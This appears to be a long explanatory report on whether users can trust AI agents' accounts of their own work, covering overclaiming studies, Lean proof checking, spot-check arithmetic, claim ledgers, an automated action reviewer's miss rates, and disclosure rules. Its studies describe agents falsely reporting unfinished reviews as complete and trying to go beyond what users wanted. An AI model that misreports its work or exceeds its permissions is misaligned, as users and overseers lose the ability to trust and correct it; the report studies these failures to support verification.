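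Those models were far weaker than today's agents, and the participants judged answers and programs, not reports of work. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce convincing errors, but not that it causes current agents to overstate what they have done.

The Redwood Research essay argues that current models falsely report finished work. Greenblatt calls the behavior "apparent-success-seeking" and blames it mainly on how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. The parts that Opus 4.5 skipped tended to be harder ones, where a failed attempt would have been obvious. It then wrote a long list of what it had done, sometimes with check marks, and played down or left out the rest. Greenblatt suspects this came from a collection of habits that did well in training rather than a deliberate plan.

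If so, overclaiming is closer to habit than to the bluffing in the Confidence Game, where the prompt described what the agent would gain by being believed. The OverclaimBench prompts offered no reward for claiming a full review.

### Agents that lose track of their work

Agents could also give false reports because they lose track of what they have done. The software that runs an agent often shortens or summarizes the record of earlier steps to save space. Xiao and colleagues point out that if a failed test drops out of the summary, the agent may sincerely report that everything passed. Such an agent would need better records, and rewarding it for honesty would not help much.

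Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Greenblatt saw Opus 4.5 stop early mostly when its context window was nearly full. Agents also seem to confuse related things. In the proof review, some agents that certified a faulty proof had corrected the faulty step without noting the change, as if they had recognized a familiar argument and not checked the one they were given. Similarly, an agent that has listed and compiled 221 files could treat this as having read them.

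But lost records can't easily explain the worst overclaims, because an agent that has opened one proof out of 240 has very little to lose track of. Agents on OverclaimBench that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. If lost records were the main cause, we would expect more false claims from the agents that had read the most, since their context windows were fullest.

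When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically said at once that it had not. This suggests that the model already had this information when it wrote its report. However, Xiao and colleagues warn that a later answer may reflect a new judgment. The question itself could have led the model to look again or to agree with an implied criticism.

Records from real use don't show which explanation is right. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause in 48.17% of the cases where an agent had misreported its work. Each explanation may be right for some reports. The two may also combine, since an agent that has lost track of its work may report whatever its training rewarded.

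One way to compare them would be to look for cases where agents underreport their work. An agent that had simply lost track should sometimes do this, for instance by saying that it had skipped files it had read. OverclaimBench can't detect such mistakes, because it labels every run that opened all the files as complete without examining what the agent said. Studies that start from users' complaints would probably miss them too, since few people object when an agent has done more than it reported.

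## Checking a claim without trusting the agent

An agent's account of its own work is often false, but a user doesn't always have to rely on it. If the agent has written a program, she can run it, and what she learns doesn't depend on the agent's honesty.

The delegation rule described earlier left out the option of checking. Take the same task, worth 100, with an effort of 40 and a fee of 10. Suppose the user can pay k to check the agent's result before she uses it, that the check catches every failure, and that she then does the failed tasks herself. If p is again the agent's chance of success, delegating and checking brings her, on average,

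100 − 10 − k − 40(1 − p).

An agent with a 60% chance of success was not worth using before, because delegating brought 50 and doing the work herself brought 60. With a check that costs 2, delegating brings 72. She does better this way than by working alone whenever

p > (10 + k)/40,

which is 0.30 when k = 2. The damage a failure would do has no effect on this threshold, because she catches failures before they do any. So an agent that fails most of the time can be worth using if its results are cheap to check.

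The benefit shrinks as checks get more expensive. Once a check costs 18, the threshold returns to 0.70, and she gains nothing by checking unless failures cause extra damage. If a failure would cause 500 in damage, even a check that costs 20 is worth paying for when the agent's chance of success is between 0.75 and about 0.96.

### What different claims cost to check

Roughly in order of cost, from cheapest to most expensive:

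| Claim | How the user can check it | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| "This script adds up your invoices correctly" | Run it on invoices whose total she knows | Whether it works on other invoices |
| "This theorem is true, and here is a formal proof" | Run a proof checker | Whether the formal statement matches the theorem |
| "Your supplier's contract runs out in March" | Open the linked contract and find the clause | Whether a later contract has replaced it |
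| "You should not buy this company" | Repeat the analysis, or wait several years | Most of what she wanted to know |

Running a program takes seconds, but passing tests can reassure people too much. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, partly because they found agents' code hard to review. Other research cited in the paper found that some agents' patches passed the tests but didn't work. If the agent wrote both the program and the tests, it may have overlooked the same cases in both. A user who can't read code can still try the program on her own data, such as last month's invoices.

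A judgment is harder to check, but it usually rests on facts the user can look up. If an agent advises against buying a company because its largest customer is leaving, the user can call that customer. A false claim is good reason to doubt the advice, but finding only true ones is weaker support for it, because the agent may have left out evidence against it.

### What a proof checker guarantees

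Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs. A program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the theorems it has already accepted. If a sign error breaks the argument, the kernel will reject the proof. It applies the same rules to an unknown agent's proof as to a famous mathematician's.

In Lean, someone writing a proof can mark a gap with "sorry" and fill it in later. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean's usual mark of success, a pair of blue ticks beside the theorem, can appear even when the theorem depends on another result with such a gap. A command that lists the axioms the theorem depends on will reveal the gap.

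The Lean manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead, and it describes a stricter procedure for high-risk cases. The user writes the statement to be proved herself, in a separate file, then gives that file and the agent's proof to a tool called Comparator. The tool builds the proof in a sandbox, which limits what unfamiliar code can do to her computer. According to Reservoir, Lean's package directory, a proof that passes is guaranteed to prove the statement in her file, use only the axioms she permits and be accepted by Lean's kernel.

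The kernel could contain a mistake, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean has had such a bug. So Comparator can also run a second checker, which other programmers wrote independently. An invalid proof would then have to get past both. But no checker can confirm that the user's file expresses what she meant.

### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. Outsiders couldn't try the model because OpenAI hadn't released it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A mathematician could easily need longer than that to check a result.

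About 45% of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released came with some Lean code. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three that had none. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) explains that one sign error had broken the argument of one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI had warned in the notes accompanying the release that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

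The withdrawals are very weak evidence that Lean works, because the three papers shared one error. If errors were equally common with and without Lean code, a single error would still have been in a paper without it about 55% of the time. A much better reason to trust Lean is that the kernel checks every step.

The Lean code also didn't always cover the result a reader would care about. According to Xena, in around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, so the code doesn't confirm the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that a paper had Lean code could easily assume that the code proved the theorem in the title.

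This doesn't mean that any of the 38 theorems is false. When the post appeared in mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the code with the papers or run the other tests the post recommends, and its author had no reason to expect failures.

### Whether the formal statement matches the paper

A formal statement that differs from the intended theorem can be either false or true, and Lean protects only against the false ones. Xena gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal version is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but will reject any attempt to prove it, so the author will discover the mistake.

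A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from calculus, the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set has a highest point. The correct version is that there is a point x where the function is at least as high as at every point y. Swapping the order gives a statement that for every y there is an x where the function is at least as high as at y, which is trivially true because x can be y. A valid proof takes one line, and Lean will accept it. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) lists other ways a file can pass without containing the theorem, such as defining a difficult concept as "true" or proving only one direction of an "if and only if".

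*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of mismatch occurs. An agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference, 23.8 of 29.5 percentage points, came from real errors.

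Giving the agent Lean's error messages helped it produce many more well-formed statements, but nearly half of the extra ones failed the test of meaning. An agent that revises a statement until the errors stop may well change what it means. Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. When GPT-5.2 judged translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it rejected 54 that Lean had accepted, but a later review found translation errors in only four of them.

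To confirm a theorem, a person has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but not the proof. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits in two lines, while a proof that Anthropic generated runs to 13 million lines of code. Xena's author tried to check that proof on their own machine, but it ran out of memory. The check succeeded on a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic lent, so it still relied on the company that had made the claim.

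Machine checking saves less work for theorems about complicated objects. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that Lean accepts the proof, since most mistakes in them would presumably make the theorem false and impossible to prove.

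### The arithmetic of spot checks

Most of what agents produce has no formal proof, and reading all of it would defeat the purpose of delegating. The user can check a random sample instead. Suppose an agent says it reviewed 100 files but skipped 20, and that she can tell whether it skipped a file by comparing the file with the agent's notes. If she checks five, the chance that she happens to pick only files it did review is

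(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) = 0.32.

So five checks expose the false claim 68% of the time, and ten expose it 90% of the time. The table gives the chance of finding at least one skipped file in other cases.

| Files skipped out of 100 | 5 checked | 10 checked | 20 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 42% | 68% |
| 20 | 68% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

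Spot checks are good at exposing an agent that skipped many files but poor at exposing one that skipped only one or two. If the user initially thinks it equally likely that the agent read everything or skipped 20 files, ten clean checks should raise her belief in a full review from 50% to 91%.

Random checks are also a poor way to find defects. If one of the 100 files contains a serious bug, ten random checks have only a 10% chance of including that file. She should use the checks to decide whether to accept the agent's claim that it reviewed the files, and have the review redone if she finds one it skipped.

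She has to choose the files at random, after the agent has finished. An agent that knew in advance which ten she would check could read those and skip the rest. Checking the first ten on the list has a similar weakness, because an agent that gave up partway would probably have read them.

### Ledgers that tie claims to actions

If a user has a log of the agent's actions, software can check some claims in full. OverclaimBench, for example, used a program to work out which of 100 files an agent had opened, without needing to check only a sample. Smyth and colleagues cite recent work by Kim and others and by Ko and others on claim-to-evidence ledgers, which check individual claims against the actions or evidence that support them.

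A ledger for a coding task might look like this:

| Claim in the report | Evidence in the log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I read all 100 files" | Commands that opened 80 files | False |
| "All 212 tests pass" | A test run with 212 passes, followed by another edit | Out of date |
| "I fixed the login error" | An edit to the login code, but no attempt to log in | Unconfirmed |
| "The code is now secure" | No single action could show this | A judgment |

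The log has to come from the software that runs the agent, because an agent that can write its own log entries could invent evidence for its claims. A ledger tests only the claims an agent makes. The claim "I found two problems" would pass if the agent did find two, even if it had left 20 files unopened. The ledger would catch that omission only if it had a line for each file the user asked about.

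A matching action also doesn't always show that a claim is true. The agent may have opened a file but displayed only one line of it, or run a bad test suite. But a ledger makes spot checks easier, because it directs the user to the relevant part of a long log.

### Trial tasks

A user can start a track record by giving a new agent a few small tasks. Tasks whose answers she already knows are best, because she can check them with almost no effort and a failure does no harm. Two successes can be enough to justify delegating when failure does no extra damage, as in the earlier example with imagined results.

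This works only if the agent does about as well on the real task as on the trials. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that an agent is steady, succeeding on 95% of tasks of any size, and a 20% chance that it is uneven, succeeding on 95% of small tasks and 50% of large ones. Her estimate for a large task is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.86.

Suppose a person is 80% sure that an agent is steady and estimates its chance of succeeding at a large task at 0.86. After 50 successful small tasks, her estimate should still be 0.86, because both kinds of agent do equally well on small tasks, so no number of them can help her tell which kind she has. A single large task can help, and if the agent fails it, her belief that the agent is steady should fall from 80% to 29%.

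This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to deceive her. In the work by Smyth and colleagues, simpler tasks didn't reliably produce false reports, so a trial with ten files might have made the same agents look honest. An agent that is trying to deceive her can behave well until the stakes are high enough to make cheating worthwhile.

A better trial is as long and tedious as the real job. A user who wants a 100-file review could first give the agent last year's files, whose problems she already knows. She should remove last year's findings first and not mention that it is a test.

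### Agreement between two agents

Asking a second agent often takes less effort than checking a claim directly, but its agreement is weaker evidence if the two agents tend to make the same mistakes. If two agents each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. They therefore agree on 68% of questions, and they are right on about 94% of those (0.64/0.68).

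Suppose two agents share a base model, which leads both to the same answer, right or wrong, on some fraction of questions. On the rest, their errors are independent.

| Questions on which the shared model decides both answers | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 94% |
| Half | 84% | 86% |
| Four in five | 94% | 82% |
| All | 100% | 80% |

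If the two agents are very similar, the second adds almost nothing to the 80% confidence she could have from the first alone. If a failure would do 100 in extra damage, so that her threshold is 85%, their agreement justifies delegating if they are independent but not if they are very similar.

If two agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they should disagree on about a third of yes-or-no questions. If they hardly ever disagree, either they are much more accurate than the user thinks or they tend to make the same errors, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that a claim is true.

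Agreement between independent agents is stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers. Two agents that both get a date wrong will seldom choose the same wrong date, so if they agree, they are very probably right. With ten equally likely wrong answers, the probability that they are right is over 99%. Agents that share a model can still repeat the same wrong date.

Using models from different companies helps only partly. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judge translations, and Gemini accepted 98.7% of those that GPT-5.2 accepted. They warn that this isn't independent confirmation, because different language models make correlated errors. However, a human expert also accepted nearly all of a sample of 70 translations that both models had accepted. Gemini was probably right most of the time, but it changed very few of GPT-5.2's decisions.

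A second agent can also be wrong when it objects, especially if it is the weaker of the two. When GPT-5.2 rejected translations by the two newer models, most of the errors were GPT-5.2's. A disagreement between two agents shows the user where to check, but she still has to find out which is right.

### Why people stop checking

Checking takes time, and it is sometimes reasonable to stop. In the example at the start of this section, a check that costs 2 is worth making only while the agent's chance of success is below about 97%, if failures do no extra damage. But a user who stops checking no longer learns how often the agent succeeds, so if the developer replaces the model with one that succeeds 85% of the time, she may not notice for a long time.

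Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that even experienced developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Those developers know how an error could harm them, but someone new to agents has to decide how much to check with less idea of what could go wrong.

People also stop paying attention to what they approve when they have to click "approve" over and over, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the coding agent's permission requests, and the company later gave a figure of 97% for individual actions.

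The percentages alone can't show how serious the problem is, since an attentive user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. A better measure would be how often people approve a request they would have refused after reading it carefully. A company could measure this by mixing some clearly harmful requests into a test session and counting how many of them users approve.

Anthropic had another model review the agent's riskier actions. This reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. The original version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to go beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that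 Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

The same system's quick first stage missed only 6.6% of those cases, but it blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions. Anthropic added a slower second stage to reduce the interruptions and accepted more misses in return. The automated check still involves the trade-off between safety and interruptions that people face when they approve actions by hand.

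Being able to check a claim may also reassure people, even if they never do. In the citation experiment described earlier, citations raised trust although participants looked at only 9.77% of them. Trusting a claim without checking it can be sensible when the claim is public. If 1,000 people read a paper and each has a 1% chance of checking it carefully, somebody almost certainly will, and everyone else can benefit. An agent's report on a user's own files usually has only one reader, so if she checks one report in ten, the other nine go unchecked.

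## Disclosure rules and what each would fix

Checking takes time, and some facts are out of a user's reach. She can't find out alone how often an agent has failed for other people, or whether its developer earns a commission on what it recommends. Disclosure rules would make developers supply such facts. People who call for "transparency" about AI agents may mean any of four things:

| What the user learns | Example | What it helps her decide |
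|---|---|---|
| That she is dealing with an AI | "I am an AI agent writing for Dana Reyes" | Whether her assumptions about people apply |
| How reliable the agent was in tests | "Correct on 94% of 500 contracts" | Whether to delegate |
| What the agent did on this task, and what it left undone | "Opened 80 of 100 files" | Whether to accept the result or check it |
| Who gains if she relies on it | "We earn 4% if you book this hotel" | Which way the advice may lean |

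None of these disclosures can replace another. A travel-booking agent can identify itself as an AI without the user knowing whether it gets dates right, how many hotels it compared, or who pays its developer.

### What developers disclose now

The most detailed survey is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covers 30 prominent general-purpose agents as of the end of 2025. The researchers filled in 45 fields about each agent from documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers. They then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents.

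Eight of the fields for each agent covered safety, for a total of 240 across all agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these, and the gaps were largest for agents sold to businesses.

| Kind of agent | Number of agents | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat programs with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

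Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. The agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in one each.

Developers had published safety evaluations of only four of the agents themselves: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Nearly all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a user could often find a document about the underlying model. But Staufer and colleagues point out that an agent's behavior also depends on its tools, memory and instructions. With so few model families in use, a user who asks a second product to confirm the first one's answer may not get an independent check, because both products may run on the same model.

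Even if every safety field were filled in, a user couldn't use them to estimate an agent's chance of success on her task. Benchmark results are a better guide, and developers had published them for nine of the 30 agents. Ten agents showed a detailed record of their actions and reasoning on each task, and six showed a summary of their reasoning but no detailed record.

Staufer and colleagues also conclude that most agents don't identify themselves as AI by default. For 21 of the 30 agents, they base this on finding no documented default. They didn't test how the agents behaved, and an agent may identify itself even if its developer never documented that. They have better evidence about six agents that visit websites under the same label as an ordinary Chrome browser, which makes their visits look like a person's.

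The survey predates the European rules below, so some of the gaps may have closed.

### What the law requires

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies can skip this disclosure only when it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with an AI, or when an exception for law enforcement applies. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

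Lawmakers have postponed other parts of the Act through the Digital Omnibus package, but Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me?* describes Article 50 as largely untouched. Its one delay was for the invisible, machine-readable marks required on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Systems already on the market in August had until December 2, 2026, to add them. The marks aren't required on source code, which is most of what a coding agent produces.

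The more important delay for someone choosing an agent affects the Act's rule that high-risk AI systems must come with instructions stating how accurate the systems were in tests. This rule is the closest the Act comes to requiring a reliability figure. The Omnibus postponed it, until August 2028 for AI in products such as robot-assisted surgical devices. Most everyday agents don't count as high-risk, so their developers won't have to give users this figure even then.

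The Act doesn't mention agents by name. In its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the European Commission explains how it thinks Article 50 applies to them:

- An agent should disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting.
- If the developer can't tell in advance whether an agent will contact people, the agent should identify itself whenever contact is reasonably likely.
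- An agent should also identify itself to its own user at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorization or reports back.
- A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant".

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* argues that the guidelines go beyond the Act's wording. Article 50 covers systems "intended" to interact with people, but the Commission includes any agent capable of doing so. A developer who lost a case over this point could have reasonable grounds for appeal.

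A notice that an agent is an AI adds little for its user, who chose to use one. It mainly protects other people, such as the professor who received an email from a student's agent in the OpenClaw study. The duty to name the person behind the agent also protects outsiders. Under that rule, a hotel learns that the agent acts for Ms Reyes, but she doesn't learn that the hotel pays the agent's developer.

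When an agent relies on another AI system's output, the Commission asks it to identify itself to its users. That could help a user whose main agent has passed on its subagents' claims without checking them. But the text doesn't clearly require the agent to point out which claims came from another system.

Other laws partly cover the remaining disclosures. Since 2019, California has banned passing off a bot as a person in order to sell something or influence a vote. EU consumer law requires companies that show search results to disclose when someone has paid for a higher position, though it is unclear whether a shopping agent's single recommendation counts as a search result. Under general false advertising laws, a developer can't invent a success rate. But none of these laws requires the developer of an ordinary agent to publish its success rate, or the agent to list what it left undone.

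### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have written honesty rules that go further than the law. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the version of October 29, 2026, makes honesty and transparency one of five core values, under which a model should be truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

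In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the October version with the previous one. He welcomes a new section under which the model should make its actions easy for people to follow and flag any signs that it is misaligned. He regrets that OpenAI also moved its rule on controlling and communicating side effects from a level that users can't override to one that they can, though the move may change little in practice.

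In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have. It wants them to be helpful and honest and to avoid deceptive actions, and it describes being honest about what one did and didn't do as part of good professional work.

Both companies therefore ask their models to report their work and their uncertainty accurately. But such a rule can't make a model disclose its success rate, because a model normally has no information about how its work turned out for other users. The developer would have to measure the rate and supply it.

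Rules don't guarantee that models will follow them, either. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. The GPT-5.6 models that often misled users on OverclaimBench came out before the August and October changes, so their results don't test those changes. Claude Opus 5, which came out after Anthropic's constitution, did better than the other models but still misled the user in most of its incomplete runs.

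When a company publishes rules for its model, outsiders can test the model against them. OpenAI has built such a test itself, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents as a way to measure how well models follow its Model Spec. A pass rate on the honesty rules would be more useful to a new user than the rules themselves.

### Why sellers might disclose without a rule

Some economists would expect good developers to publish their success rates unprompted. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, contain the classic argument. Buyers should infer that a silent seller has something to hide and assume the worst, so every seller with anything better to report will report it.

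Suppose five developers sell agents that succeed on 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of tasks. The user knows these five rates but not which agent has which. A developer publishes its rate if doing so makes its agent look better than staying silent would.

| Agents whose developers are silent | What she expects from a silent one | Whose developers gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70% | 80% and 90% |
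| 50%, 60% and 70% | 60% | 70% |
| 50% and 60% | 55% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | Nobody's |

In the end she knows every agent's success rate, although no law made anyone publish it. The argument depends on five premises:

1. Each developer knows how reliable its agent is.
2. It can prove the figure and can't get away with a false one.
3. Publishing the figure costs nothing.
4. Users know that developers have the figure.
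5. Users notice silence and draw the right conclusion from it.

The premises about who knows the figure are doubtful for agents, because a developer may never have tested its agent on the kind of task the user has in mind. Suppose half of the developers, regardless of how good their agents are, haven't tested them, and users can't tell which ones. A silent developer may then have nothing to report. If the developers who know that their rate is 50% or 60% also keep quiet, the average silent agent succeeds about 66% of the time. Those developers are better off silent, because users will expect their agents to do as well as that average.

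A developer that isn't allowed to lie can still publish only the results from the benchmark on which its agent does best. Testing also costs money. If the expense hurts a developer as much as looking 12 percentage points worse would, the developer of the 70% agent will stay silent, as will the developers of the two weaker agents. Users will expect 60% from a silent agent, while publishing would leave the 70% agent's developer with the equivalent of only 58%.

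The many empty fields in the AI Agent Index are consistent with at least one premise being false, but we can't tell from them which one. A company may have left a field blank because its results were bad, because it had no results, or because it didn't expect customers to care.

### How people respond to silence

Jin, Luca and Martin tested the premise about users' conclusions in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In each pair of participants, the sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the receiver or show nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. All of this was common knowledge, and showing the number was free, so the other premises held by design.

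Senders showed high numbers and often hid low ones, although in theory every sender with a number above 1 should have shown it. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough and guessed too high when they saw no number. Senders predicted these guesses accurately on average, so many of those who hid their numbers knew that doing so benefited them.

Receivers did learn when they found out the true number after every round. Someone using an agent for the first time has had no such feedback, and may never get it if she doesn't notice when the agent fails. So the argument from silence is least reliable for people who have no track record to go on.

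A legal duty to disclose would remove the need for suspicion, but sellers could still hide bad news in a complicated format. In *Complex Disclosure* (2022), a later experiment by the same researchers, senders had to report the number truthfully but could present it as a long sum that the receiver had to add up. Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time, and receivers made mistakes that benefited the senders.

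The AI Agent Index includes a disclosure that is true but uninformative. HubSpot's documentation for its Breeze agents mentions that an outside firm had tried to break into the system, but gives neither the methods nor the results. This would satisfy a rule that only required companies to mention outside testing. To be useful to a newcomer, a rule would have to specify which figure companies must disclose and where.

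### When declaring an interest makes advice worse

A user who learns that her agent's developer earns a commission can discount the agent's advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested whether such disclosure protects people. Participants guessed how much money was in a jar of coins that they saw briefly from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had examined it up close.

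Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not by enough to offset the higher suggestions. Disclosure therefore made their guesses worse and increased the advisers' earnings.

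Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once the other person had been warned, and they may have raised their figures to offset the discount they expected. It is hard to say whether an agent would do the first, but the second requires only an incentive to be believed, not a conscience. It resembles Lovén and Tarkoma's model, in which a user who demands higher stated confidence gets more exaggeration.

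The jar experiment suggests a precaution, which is to have the program that displays the agent's answer add the notice about commissions without telling the agent. The agent then couldn't adjust its advice to the notice during the conversation, although it might still learn in training that users discount its recommendations.

Disclosure may also change the seller's behavior, not just the buyer's. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. A developer who has to print "we earn 4% on this booking" beside every recommendation may decide that the commission isn't worth it, which would help even users who never read the notice.

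### Trust lost by admitting to AI

Revealing that an AI did the work tends to lower trust, however good the work is. Schilke and Reimann's *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025) reports 13 experiments in which people placed less trust in professors, analysts, investment funds and others who disclosed using AI than in those who didn't. Neither the wording of the disclosure nor whether it was voluntary made an important difference. But trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the AI use.

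Those experiments were about people who use AI. An older field experiment is more relevant to agents. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues had either a human or a voice chatbot make sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. When the chatbot didn't identify itself, it sold as much as proficient human salespeople and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself at the start of the call, it sold almost 80% less.

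Some of those customers may have been right to hang up, since a sale doesn't prove the customer benefited. But the chatbot followed the same script with or without the notice, so the notice gave them no information about the offer.

Telling people that an AI wrote a message doesn't always make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about public policy. Some participants saw a label saying an AI wrote it, some saw a label naming a human expert as the author, and the rest saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels didn't significantly affect how much the message changed people's views. Everett and colleagues found something similar with moral advice, where people said they trusted AI less but followed its advice about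 as much. People may be more resistant to a chatbot that phones them than to an argument they read.

A notice that lowers trust in every agent equally can't help a user tell good agents from bad ones. Suppose it lowers all her estimates by 10 percentage points, and she needs 70% to delegate. She would stop using a 60% agent that she had estimated at 75%, and gain 10 per task in the earlier example. She would also stop using a 75% agent that she had estimated correctly, and lose 5 per task.

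This loss of trust is also a reason to make the notice compulsory. A developer with a good agent wants to publish its success rate, but telling customers that it is an AI can hurt sales even when the agent is excellent. If the notice were voluntary, developers who gave it would lose customers to those who didn't.

### Five proposals

Three questions help in judging a disclosure rule: Can anyone fake the information? Does it reach users when they are deciding whether to believe the agent? Is there evidence that it changes their decisions?

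| Proposal | Can someone fake it? | Does it reach her in time? | Does it change decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured success rate for each kind of task | Inventing it is risky, but choosing easy tests is simple | Only if it appears where she delegates | Yes, with simple prediction models |
| Statement of scope with every report | Easily if the agent writes it, less easily if software does | Yes, before she accepts the result | No direct evidence |
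| Notice of version changes | A developer can leave changes out | Yes, if the product displays it | No direct evidence |
| Declared incentives | Indirect payments are easy to leave out | Yes, if it is beside the recommendation | Yes, but sometimes for the worse |
| Independent audit | Less easily if the seller doesn't choose the auditor | Rarely at present | Yes, with restaurants |

### Measured reliability by task

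Disclosing a separate success rate for each task would help users decide what to delegate. Suppose a user has equal numbers of invoices and contract reviews, and the agent from the earlier example gets 90% of the invoices and 40% of the reviews right. As before, a correctly completed task is worth 100 to her, doing it herself takes effort equivalent to 40, and the agent's fee is 10. If the agent claims 95% confidence on everything and she believes it, she delegates everything and averages 55 per task. If she sees only its overall success rate of 65%, she does all the work herself and averages 60. If she sees both rates, she delegates the invoices, reviews the contracts herself and averages 70.

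People respond to published accuracy figures. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) told participants how accurate a prediction model had been on past data. Participants given a higher figure trusted the model more and followed it more often, but the effect shrank once they had seen for themselves how well the model did. A published figure should therefore matter most to new users, though the participants were predicting the outcomes of speed dates, not delegating work to an agent.

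Measured rates shouldn't replace stated confidence altogether. A user can't work out which tasks to keep for herself from an average rate, but she can from stated confidence if it separates likely successes from likely failures, as agent B's did. A developer could give her both by publishing how often the agent was right when it said "95%".

The main way to cheat is to choose favorable tests. A shared list of task types, with test cases that developers don't see in advance, would make this harder. A user's documents may still differ from any test set, so the figure is a starting estimate that she should revise as results come in. The figure also has to appear in the product when she hands over the task, because few people will look for it in a technical report.

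### A statement of scope

A statement of scope lists what the agent did and didn't cover. OverclaimBench shows why it matters who writes it. In 1,140 runs, agents completed 366 reviews, falsely claimed to have completed 409, and left about 213 incomplete without mentioning the gap. If a rule made agents write a statement every time, the agents in those roughly 213 runs would have to either disclose what they skipped or falsely claim to have covered it.

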